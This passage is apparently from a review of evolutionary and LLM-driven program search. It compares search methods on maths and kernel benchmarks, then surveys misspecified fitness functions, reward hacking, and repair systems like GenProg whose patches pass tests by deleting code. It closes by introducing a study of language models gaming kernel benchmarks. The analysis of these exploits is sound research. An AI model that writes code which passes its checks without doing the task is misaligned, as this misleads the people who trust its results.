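The remaining method, sequential sampling, generates programs in batches of 20. Each new prompt includes three programs chosen at random from those in the previous batch that ran successfully, along with their results. The process restarts after ten batches. The method therefore builds on earlier programs without favouring the ones that scored well.

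| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
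| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on two. Against sequential sampling, it won on three, tied on two and lost on four. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a few of these results could change with a rerun. AlphaEvolve's results are not directly comparable, because it probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts.

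The results are poor evidence that ShinkaEvolve's complex methods help, but they do not show that retaining information is useless. Sequential sampling did better than independent sampling on four problems, tied on three and did worse on two. Choosing only programs that run is also a weak kind of selection.

Gideoni and colleagues found the same pattern on two other kinds of task. On ten heuristic-programming tasks, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised evolutionary system, on six, but independent sampling did so on only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so both simple methods needed an extra step in which the model repeatedly debugged its program.

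### Formulations, prompts and noisy scores

For the uncertainty inequality, the choice of search space mattered more than the choice of search method. The task is to find a function that gives the lowest possible bound, and AlphaEvolve's formulation built that function from only a few terms of a series. All the methods reached 0.3521 with this formulation, down from 0.3523 before AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, and all three methods reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. Reformulating the problem improved the bound roughly twenty times as much as searching the old formulation had.

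They also tried smaller search spaces. When they limited the radius of the circles in circle packing to 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. Whatever their design, the methods evidently had enough budget to reach the best result possible in a small search space, but an expert had to change the space to make a better result possible.

Advice in the prompt can also make a search look efficient. ShinkaEvolve reached its best circle packing in all three runs with its usual expert hints, but in only one of three without them. The simple methods did worse with the hints than without them. Published comparisons often give each system its own prompt, so readers can mistake a difference in advice for a difference in search.

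The search for agent scaffolds, which are programs that organise a series of calls to a language model, had a different problem. The scaffolds were meant to answer questions from a mathematics competition. Following earlier practice, Gideoni and colleagues scored each one three times on 30 questions from 2024, then tested the winners on the 2025 competition. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for every search method. A hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer lost only about five points, and it beat all the scaffolds found by search.

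The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that does not explain why accuracy dropped more for the searched scaffolds. When Gideoni and colleagues rescored those scaffolds ten times on the original questions, their accuracy was lower than in the first scoring. The searches had largely selected scaffolds that scored well by luck the first time, like the coin-tossing classifiers described earlier. With more tests, the estimated probability that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat the one from independent sampling was 0.49.

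A population can retain useful information only if the scores contain it. Testing the most promising scaffolds again before choosing one took fairly little extra work, and it let independent sampling find a better scaffold, which performed about as well as a vote among ten answers.

### Comparing methods by tokens

Researchers commonly compare these systems by the number of programs each one generates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favours evolution. The cost of using a language model depends on the number of tokens, which are short pieces of text, in its input and output. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to be edited and part of the archive, and it grows during a run, while a prompt for an independent sample contains only the task.

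In 600 logged runs covering three evolutionary systems and five tasks, an evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, including retries and extra calls, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, an evolutionary proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample. Token use also differed among the evolutionary systems, by a factor of up to 1.9 on the same task.

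At equal token cost, and with programs that exploited the scorer removed, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task. It lost slightly on one, but that result was statistically indistinguishable from a tie. On the other three, all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, evolution won by 23% to 28%. The goal of that problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that it allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones. Gideoni and colleagues also found that both of their methods that built on earlier programs beat independent sampling on a Heilbronn problem.

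Evolution showed almost no advantage on the other tasks, but its advantage may be greater at larger budgets. Oved and colleagues had 8,000 independent samples per task, so they could compare the two methods over only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. By then independent sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of its budget added nothing on circle packing and 3.6% on the task where it helped most. Evolution was still improving, so they regard their margins as lower bounds. A percentage margin can also understate a difference on problems such as circle packing, where the last fraction of a percent is the hardest to gain.

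### Experiments in which selection helped

A cleaner test of selection would keep the prompts the same and change only which program the model edits. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) came close to this in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*. They compared repeated sampling, in which the model always edits the original program, with Hill Sampling, in which it edits the best program found so far. A new program replaces the current best if it scores at least as well. Both methods used the same model and number of responses, with one program in each prompt.

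Hill Sampling did better on circle packing and Erdős' minimum overlap problem, and about equally well on sums and differences of sets. On circle packing it beat all published results in under five hours, after 14 rounds of 512 edits. This is good evidence that selection helps on some problems, though each method had only three runs per problem.

It is also evidence that retaining one program can be enough. On the minimum overlap problem, Beck and colleagues tried keeping several top programs, adding random or dissimilar ones, and evolving separate subpopulations, but each variant did worse than keeping only the best program. The tie on sets may have more to do with the search space than with selection, because the starting code used only integers below 250, while the best known sets contain far larger numbers.

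Selection can matter much more when good solutions need many successive improvements. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) searched for a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. They compared four versions of their method with the same budget of 25,600 generated programs. Some versions reused earlier programs as starting points, and some also trained the language model during the search.

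| Reuses earlier programs | Trains the model | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| No | Yes | 5,274 |
| Yes | No | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds. Reusing earlier programs as starting points cut the runtime by 61% with the model unchanged, while training the model without reuse cut it by about 1%. The rule for choosing starting points favoured programs that had led to good results and gave a bonus to those that had rarely been tried. No version continued from randomly chosen programs, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of choosing good programs from the benefit of continuing from any earlier program. The table also appears to show single runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be mostly luck.

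On four other tasks, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave independent sampling and OpenEvolve the same number of samples. OpenEvolve did better on both autocorrelation inequalities and on removing noise from biological data. Independent sampling did better on the minimum overlap problem, where its result of 0.380906 also beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its long prompts caused many of its responses to be cut off. But by the argument of Oved and colleagues, those prompts also gave it a larger budget.

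A record by itself is no evidence that selection helped. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* reports the ten circle-packing records mentioned earlier, but its starting program had already beaten all ten of the old records before the language model made its first change. The search then raised the total score across all the targets by about 1%.

### Frozen models and models that learn during the search

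In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, the language model's weights do not change during a run, so the run can retain information only in stored programs, scores and notes. If this archive is deleted, the next run starts from the beginning.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) uses a system of this kind. "Reinforced" refers to a reward designed for the problem, not to training. A Zarankiewicz number is the largest number of ones that fit in a grid of zeros and ones without some forbidden pattern, in this case any three rows and three columns that meet only in ones. A valid grid earned a reward in proportion to its number of ones, doubled if the grid equalled the best so far and quadrupled if it beat it.

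The search settled three previously unknown values, including 116 for a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns, for under $30 per grid size. It also gave lower bounds for 41 other open cases, but reached the known value in only four of the seven solved cases that Bhan and colleagues tried. They did not compare the system with independent sampling, so the results do not show how much selection contributed.

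TTT-Discover, the method that Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested on kernels, updates the model's weights as it searches. In each of 50 steps the model generates 512 programs, and the system then trains it on the results. A run costs about $500. The training is unusual because the goal is one excellent program, not a good average. An attempt with reward R gets the weight

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the attempts)

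Suppose two attempts have rewards of 1 and 2. With β = 1, their weights are 0.54 and 1.46. With β = 5, they are 0.01 and 1.99, so almost all of the training signal comes from the better attempt. The formula has the same form as fitness-proportionate selection with fitness e^(βR), but it changes the model's tendency to write certain programs instead of changing a stored population.

In the kernel experiment, adding this training to reuse cut the best runtime by a further 42%, while training for average reward instead cut it by only about 4%. Beck and colleagues found something similar when they updated a model's weights with an evolution strategy. The average score rose, but the best score was highest when they set the learning rate to zero, which leaves the weights unchanged. A model that has learned to write reliably good programs may write fewer unusual ones, and one of those may be the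 program that gets the best score. Their versions that rewarded the best of several responses did not beat Hill Sampling either, so changing the objective did not fully solve the problem.

Training a large model during every search takes a lot of compute, and some researchers have tried to get the same benefit with less. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests what to change, and a larger frozen model writes the program.

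Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, use a written memory instead of training the model. The memory holds practical lessons, such as how to avoid a common error, and ideas that have raised the score. The system adapts those ideas to the program the model is about to edit. Adding the memory to two existing search frameworks, in place of training, gave better scores on all five mathematical tasks and used 83% to 85% less computation.

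The margins over training were often tiny. For example, with the larger model on the minimum overlap problem, the result was 0.380862 with the memory and 0.380876 with training. Liu and colleagues also took the training scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the training, so variation between runs could account for some of the differences. Their evidence that the memory itself is useful is stronger. They ran the same frameworks with neither memory nor training, and adding the memory improved the best score in all nine combinations of framework, model and task. But writing and consulting the memory takes extra calls to the language model, so a comparison with equal token use would be needed to show that the memory helps more than using those calls to generate more programs.

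## What it means for a fitness function to be badly specified

An efficient search raises the score quickly, which helps the designer only if the score measures what the designer wants. A fitness function is badly specified, or misspecified, when the search space contains exploits (candidates that score well without meeting the intended goal) and a run has a realistic chance of producing one.

Almost every score has a gap somewhere, so it matters whether selection can reach it. In the worked example at the start, x³ + x² + 1 could have scored well because of such a gap, but excluding powers above x² would have prevented this without changing the score. The quality of a fitness function therefore depends on the search space as well as the score.

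More test cases would also have closed that gap, because the rival formula only overfitted the three points. For the gaps described below, adding cases produced in the same way cannot help, because a candidate can keep its high score on any number of them and still fail at the goal.

Many of the best-known examples come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated organisms. It lists misspecified fitness functions separately from runs that exposed bugs in software or hardware. But a bug in the evaluator also makes the score diverge from the goal, so it fits the definition too.

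### A measure that misses the point

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, each with a small neural network that drove its joints. The body and the network evolved together. Sims wanted creatures that could move across land, so the fitness function was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds.

The first runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Falling turned their height into speed, and some did a somersault to travel further.

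A rough calculation shows why selection would favour height. If a thin pole h metres tall tips over without its foot slipping, its centre moves sideways by h/2 metres. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of h/20 metres per second, so a two-metre pole scores 0.1 and a four-metre pole scores 0.2. Every small increase in height raises the score, whereas a walking gait may need several joints to work together before it produces any speed.

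To stop creatures from turning height into movement by falling, Sims let each one settle before the test began. The simulation first ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* presents a video of the successful creatures and outtakes of some that cheated.

Fixing a flawed fitness function can introduce a new flaw. Krčah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, proposed another algorithm for evolving bodies and neural networks together. Lehman and colleagues describe Krčah's attempt to breed creatures that jump. The first fitness function measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that never moved.

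Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored almost nothing. But some creatures, built as a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole, scored nearly ten times as much as before. At the start of the test, such a creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

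Both measures are reasonable guides to jump height for a small, compact creature, but they fail for the tall bodies that selection on them produced. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would have excluded the pole trick, because the head is near the ground when the foot is high.

### A faulty simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that bring aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much force on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

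Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the physics simulator. The fault was in how it calculated the force when the hook catches the cable. If the force was too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero, as a counter with a maximum of 65,535 returns to 0 on the next count. The evolved controllers produced forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded none, and the fitness function scored these as gentle landings.

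The fitness function correctly rewarded low force, which is desirable in an aircraft brake. It would have given these controllers terrible scores if the simulator's arithmetic had been correct, so the simulator was what needed fixing.

Sims had similar trouble. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast, so errors in the simulator's motion calculations built up and pushed the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

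Lehman and colleagues also describe soft robots that evolved to exploit a shortcut meant to save computing time. The simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells upwards, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. Developers usually test simulators on ordinary motion, but a fitness function that rewards only speed doesn't keep candidates within the tested range.

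### A missing constraint

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, ideally hollow cages like the buckyball. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the fitness function was the energy it calculated. The search found very low-energy arrangements in which all the atoms sat at the same point in space.

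A simplified model shows how large such a gap can be. In this model, the energy falls by one unit for every pair of atoms within bonding distance, and nothing pushes atoms apart when they get too close. A cage of 60 atoms, each with three neighbours, has 90 such pairs. If all 60 atoms sit at one point, all 1,770 possible pairs are within bonding distance, so this impossible arrangement would score almost twenty times as well as the real molecule.

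The physicists added a rule against atoms sharing a point and ran the search again. The new results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. They had asked why the algorithm violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team had asked why the model didn't cover that case. One could also call the simulator faulty, though the model may have been accurate for every arrangement the physicists had thought of testing. The search had no limit that kept it to those arrangements.

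Lens design is a clearer example because it does not depend on an error in the simulation. An evolved optical system performed twice as well as two families of designs that an earlier study had identified as probably the best. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. No optical engineer would think to propose such a lens, so nobody had written a rule against it.

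### An accidental regularity

To study the catastrophic forgetting described earlier, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks whose connections could change during a simulated lifetime. Each network encountered a series of objects and was rewarded for eating food or punished for eating poison. The researchers randomly chose which objects were edible in each generation, so evolution could not build the answers into the networks, which had to learn them during their lifetimes.

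The best networks surprised the researchers because they had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input, yet could apparently still avoid poison. They could do this because the evaluator always alternated food and poison. A network could do the opposite of what had just been right, eating one object and leaving the next, without identifying either.

Testing these networks on new objects from the same evaluator would not have exposed the problem, because the new objects would have alternated too. Ellefsen and colleagues solved it by putting the objects in random order, so that a network that alternates is right only about half the time.

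### Whose goal the score should match

The same candidate can be an exploit for one designer and a success for another. In an experiment at the University of Freiburg, an evolution strategy that learned to play the Atari game Q*bert found a previously unreported bug. Completing the first level in a particular way made the platforms blink and the score keep rising without end. The best published score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. A designer who wanted only a high score would count this as a success, but it is an exploit if the goal was to play the game as its makers intended.

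Feldt's controllers were useless for braking, but they exposed a real bug in the simulator. This led Feldt to develop ideas about using evolution to test software, where finding such bugs is the goal. Judging whether a fitness function is badly specified requires knowing its purpose, not just the score.

### Deception

A run can also fail when the candidate that would score highest is exactly what the designer wants. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time because the score leads it in the wrong direction. They compare this with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them further in before you can get them out. A score based on how far out your fingers are would be highest once they were free, but it would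 fall when you made the necessary first push inward.

Their main experiments used simulated mazes. A neural network steered a robot with six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. The fitness function was

f = b − d

where d is the robot's distance from the goal at the end of the test and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. No position scores higher than the goal itself. But suppose b is 300, a dead end lies 20 units from the goal, and the correct route first passes through a point 80 units away. A robot that stops in the dead end scores 280, while one that has started along the correct route and stops at that point scores only 220.

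Lehman and Stanley compared this score with novelty search, which ignores the distance to the goal. It rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the robot's final position, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions of other robots, taken from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were novel when they were evaluated. With k = 2, a robot whose nearest neighbours are 1 and 3 units away has a novelty of 2. If they are 20 and 24 units away, its novelty is 22. As more robots finish in a dead end, the novelty of finishing there falls.

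Both methods used the same algorithm, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds to them. A third version chose parents at random. Each version ran 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

| Selection based on | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations needed | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
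| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Chance | 21 | – | 4 |

On the hard maze, selecting for distance worked no better than selecting at random. The same algorithm solved the maze almost every time when the score rewarded novelty instead, so the distance score caused the earlier failure, not the way the algorithm varied its networks.

Novelty search still depends on the designer's knowledge. Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots by where they finished, which is what matters in a maze. The outer walls also limited how many places a robot could finish in. When they removed two of those walls, letting robots wander into open space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and search guided by the distance score solved it in 2, a difference that is not statistically significant. In the open maze, novelty was itself a badly specified score, because a robot could earn a high one just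 by finishing at a new spot outside.

In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, the first report of the main maze results, Lehman and Stanley (2008) note another limitation of novelty search, that nothing pushes it to improve a solution once it has found one. They suggest using novelty to find an approximate answer and an ordinary fitness function to refine it.

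The designer can usually see that a deceived run has failed because it ends with a mediocre score, but a run that finds an exploit ends with an excellent score. The remedies can also conflict, because exploring more widely helps a search escape a dead end but also gives it more chances to find an exploit.

Some failures could be of either kind. If a good walker would cover more ground in ten seconds than the tallest possible tower, Sims's towers were a deceptive dead end, and a walker would still get the highest score. If a tower could grow tall enough to beat every walker, even the highest-scoring design would be the wrong one.

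### Why more search finds more exploits

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, and a search draws its candidates independently. The chance that n draws include at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Candidates drawn | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% |

A designer who tests a fitness function on 100 candidates will probably see nothing wrong with it, and may then run a search of 100,000 candidates that is almost certain to find an exploit. If the exploit outscores every candidate that does the task as intended, the search will return it as the best result, even if it appears only once.

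Closing gaps in the fitness function reduces the risk that a search finds an exploit, but a larger search can restore that risk. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, so a search of 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If the designer removes 99 of every 100 exploits, one candidate in a million is an exploit. The same search then has a 1% chance of finding one, but a search of a million candidates has a 63% chance again.

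An evolutionary search builds new candidates from those it has already selected, which can make an exploit easier or harder to find than it would be by blind sampling. Suppose an exploit needs two changes, and mutation makes each of them once in 100 tries. Blind sampling needs both at once, which happens once in 10,000 tries. If the first change alone raises the score, selection can keep it until the second appears, and the average wait for both is about 200 tries. This happened with Sims's creatures, where each increase in height raised the score slightly. If the first change lowers the score, selection tends to remove it, and the exploit may be harder to reach than by blind sampling. Selection speeds up the search for good solutions under the same conditions.

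More search also widens the gap between score and merit when the score is only a little inaccurate. Suppose each candidate's score is its true merit plus an independent error, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of a high score is merit and half is error. The best of 100 candidates scores about 3.5, of which about 1.8 is merit. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.4, of which about 2.7 is merit. The score from the larger search overstates merit by more, but the candidate is still better. An exploit like Feldt's is worse, because a search that finds it can replace a good candidate with a useless one.

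### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

When people optimize for a measure, it tends to become a worse guide to what it was meant to measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

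Skalse and colleagues provide the first formal definition of the problem for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards how to act. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the total reward that a policy can expect. The true reward corresponds to the intended goal, and the proxy reward corresponds to the score. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

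J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

The rewards are unhackable only if no change would improve the score and make the result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. The numbers in the table are the values of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | A choice that the proxy gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
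| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

Leaving out one room is harmless in the first row, but leaving out two creates a gap in the second. Treating unequal rooms as equal is safe in the third row and unsafe in the fourth, where only the kitchen's value has changed. It is hard to tell whether a simplified score is safe by looking at it.

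Even the first row becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, but their true rewards are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the robot may use any random policy, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same reward. The argument is simplest when a policy can choose randomly between two plans at the start. If two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, they must agree on a best policy and a worst one. Mix these two policies, choosing the best with probability λ. Any other policy ties with some mixture under the true reward, say at λ = 0.6, and with some mixture under the proxy, say at λ = 0.4.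 The mixture with λ = 0.5 is then worse than that policy under the true reward and better under the proxy, so the rewards are hackable. To avoid this, the two values of λ must be equal for every policy, so the rewards must rank all policies in the same order.

With a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still distinguishes some of the policies. This is closer to genetic programming, where a size limit usually makes the search space finite and most programs are deterministic. The theorem assumes that reward adds up over a series of actions, which is not true of many fitness functions. For an arbitrary score, though, one safe proxy gives 1 to every program that truly meets a certain standard and 0 to the rest. It never ranks a worse program above a better one. However, the designer has to state the goal exactly to write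 it, and selection has no basis for favoring one program over another until some program passes.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, even if no search would come across them. A reward for washing dishes would undervalue a robot that solved climate change, but a robot is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In a study they cite, researchers deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to hacking in five.

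By this standard, almost every practical fitness function is hackable, so it helps to ask whether selection can find the cases where the function departs from the designer's goal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability in a way that is closer to what designers worry about. It compares the result with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward for that base policy, so that it was a reasonable choice to begin with. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. A proxy that ranks a few good policies in the wrong order can still count as unhackable if optimising it does not reduce the true reward below that of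 the base policy.

### What the anecdotes are evidence of

The accounts in the collection are good evidence that exploits occur, because they come first-hand from the researchers involved and cover robots, optics, chemistry, geology and games. They also include a sorting program that passed its tests by returning an empty list, and digital organisms that stopped reproducing when the system tested them.

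The anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected are poor evidence of how often evolutionary algorithms exploit badly specified fitness functions. They asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers sent in stories because something had surprised them, so the collection leaves out fitness functions that worked as expected. Nobody counted the experiments behind the submissions, and the rate of surprises would be 9% if there were 1,000 experiments but 0.09% if there were 100,000.

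There is also a bias in the other direction, because published papers usually describe the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one and leave out the flawed fitness functions that came before it. Lehman and colleagues think that surprises are common, and that the most common kind is probably a score that selects for the wrong thing. They are experienced practitioners and may well be right, but a collection of chosen stories cannot establish either claim.

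About half of the stories don't involve exploits or bugs. In one, digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients but couldn't sense where it ended. The researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too far and lose a little fitness. But in one run, an organism evolved a way to count its steps, stopped exactly at the end, and got a perfect score.

In another case, a team wanted a six-legged robot that could walk after damage, so they evolved gaits for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. The search found a way to walk with no feet touching the ground, which the team had assumed was impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

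A suspiciously good score can be genuine. Babak Hodjat evolved rules for a multiplexer, the signal-selecting problem described earlier, and got solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The team suspected an exploit, but when they tested every possible input, every answer was correct. The solutions needed fewer rules because they relied on the order in which the software applied them. Like Thompson's first circuit, they might fail on a different platform, but they did what the team had asked for on the platform where they evolved.

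Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners about how often their results surprise them. Even such a survey would not show how often exploits occur unless it counted them separately from successes like Hodjat's, and it would miss any exploit that nobody noticed.

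## How often search exploits the score instead of solving the problem

Counting exploits requires checking the winners of many runs by some means other than the score that selected them. Researchers first did this on a large scale in 2015, for programs that repair other programs. Others have done it since language models began writing the candidates, and they report exploit rates from a few per cent to nearly 90 per cent.

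### Repairs that pass the tests

GenProg is a genetic programming system that fixes bugs in C programs by evolving patches. As Smith, Barr and colleagues explain in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, it starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg first finds the code that runs during the failing tests, since the bug is probably there. Mutation then deletes code in those places or copies in code from elsewhere in the program, because a programmer who got something wrong in one place has often got it right in another. A patch's fitness is a weighted count of the tests that the patched program passes. The run stops when a patched program passes them all or time runs out.

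GenProg can therefore change anything that the tests do not check. One of its repairs, described in Lehman and colleagues' collection, made a sorting program return an empty list. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so the empty list passed.

GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real software. RSRepair, a related system that tries patches at random instead of evolving them, reportedly fixed all 24 bugs its developers tried. AE, another related system, searches in a fixed order and reportedly fixed 54 of the 105. Qi, Long and colleagues obtained and checked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). The table gives the number of bugs at each stage and includes Kali, a system they built for comparison.

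| System | Bugs tried | Reported as fixed | With a patch that passes the tests | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's total fell from 55 to 18 because of faulty test scripts. Some checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which signals a normal end, and ignored its output. The total then fell from 18 to 2 because some patches gave the right output for every test input but were still wrong. For each of these patches, Qi and colleagues have a test that exposes the fault.

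GenProg produced 110 patches that passed the tests, often several for the same bug. Of these, 104 amounted to deleting a single line or block, or inserting a single return or exit statement. Deleting or skipping the code that crashes is an easy way to pass a test for the crash, and the other tests are unlikely to catch the change if they rarely use that code. Some of the patches also removed security checks, which opened new vulnerabilities.

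Kali can only remove functionality, by deleting a line or block, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or inserting a return statement. It still produced correct patches for at least as many bugs as the other three systems. On these bugs, then, GenProg's evolutionary search did no better than simply removing functionality.

Evolution did not cause the wrong patches either. GenProg had no correct patch for 16 of the 18 bugs where it had a patch that passed the tests. The same was true for 8 of 10 bugs with random search, and for 24 of 27 with both AE and Kali. All four systems had weak tests and few correct patches within reach.

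Qi and colleagues then repeated every GenProg run that had produced a wrong patch, using corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed the known faults. GenProg found no patches. One likely reason is that its search space contained few correct ones. The search space of a later system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's. The fitness function probably also gave too little guidance. Most of the bugs came with only one failing test, so the unpatched program was one test short of a perfect score, and selection had no intermediate progress to build on.

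The set of bugs was also harder than it looked. According to Qi and colleagues, 36 of the 105 supposed bugs were deliberate changes to what the program does. Prophet, which learns from human patches what a correct patch tends to look like, still produced correct patches for 14 of the 105.

Smith and colleagues examined the same weakness with held-out tests. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs that students had submitted in a beginners' C course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the specification, and a tool generated the other from a model solution. GenProg and RSRepair (under its original name, TrpAutoRepair) built patches with one set, and Smith and colleagues ran the patched programs on the other.

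The patches often broke behaviour that the first set of tests had barely covered. When a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Patches were better when the tests covered more of the code, and when a person wrote the tests instead of a tool.

The students overfitted too, and the repair systems did no worse. The course's grading system told students how many tests they had passed but not what the tests were, which is close to the information that selection uses. The students were novices writing programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison may not hold for professionals. But it suggests that people, like algorithms, overfit when their only feedback is the number of tests passed.

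### Kernels tuned to the benchmark

GenProg edits code without regard to what it means. A language model can read the task description, so it could in principle write code that handles the general case even if the evaluator scores only a few cases. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often models write such general code.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up kernels for Apple's graphics processors in 10 scientific and 12 cryptographic tasks. Each run was a (1+1) algorithm of 10 to 15 rounds, with no prompting to cheat. In each round, the model saw the current best kernel and its results, then wrote a variant.

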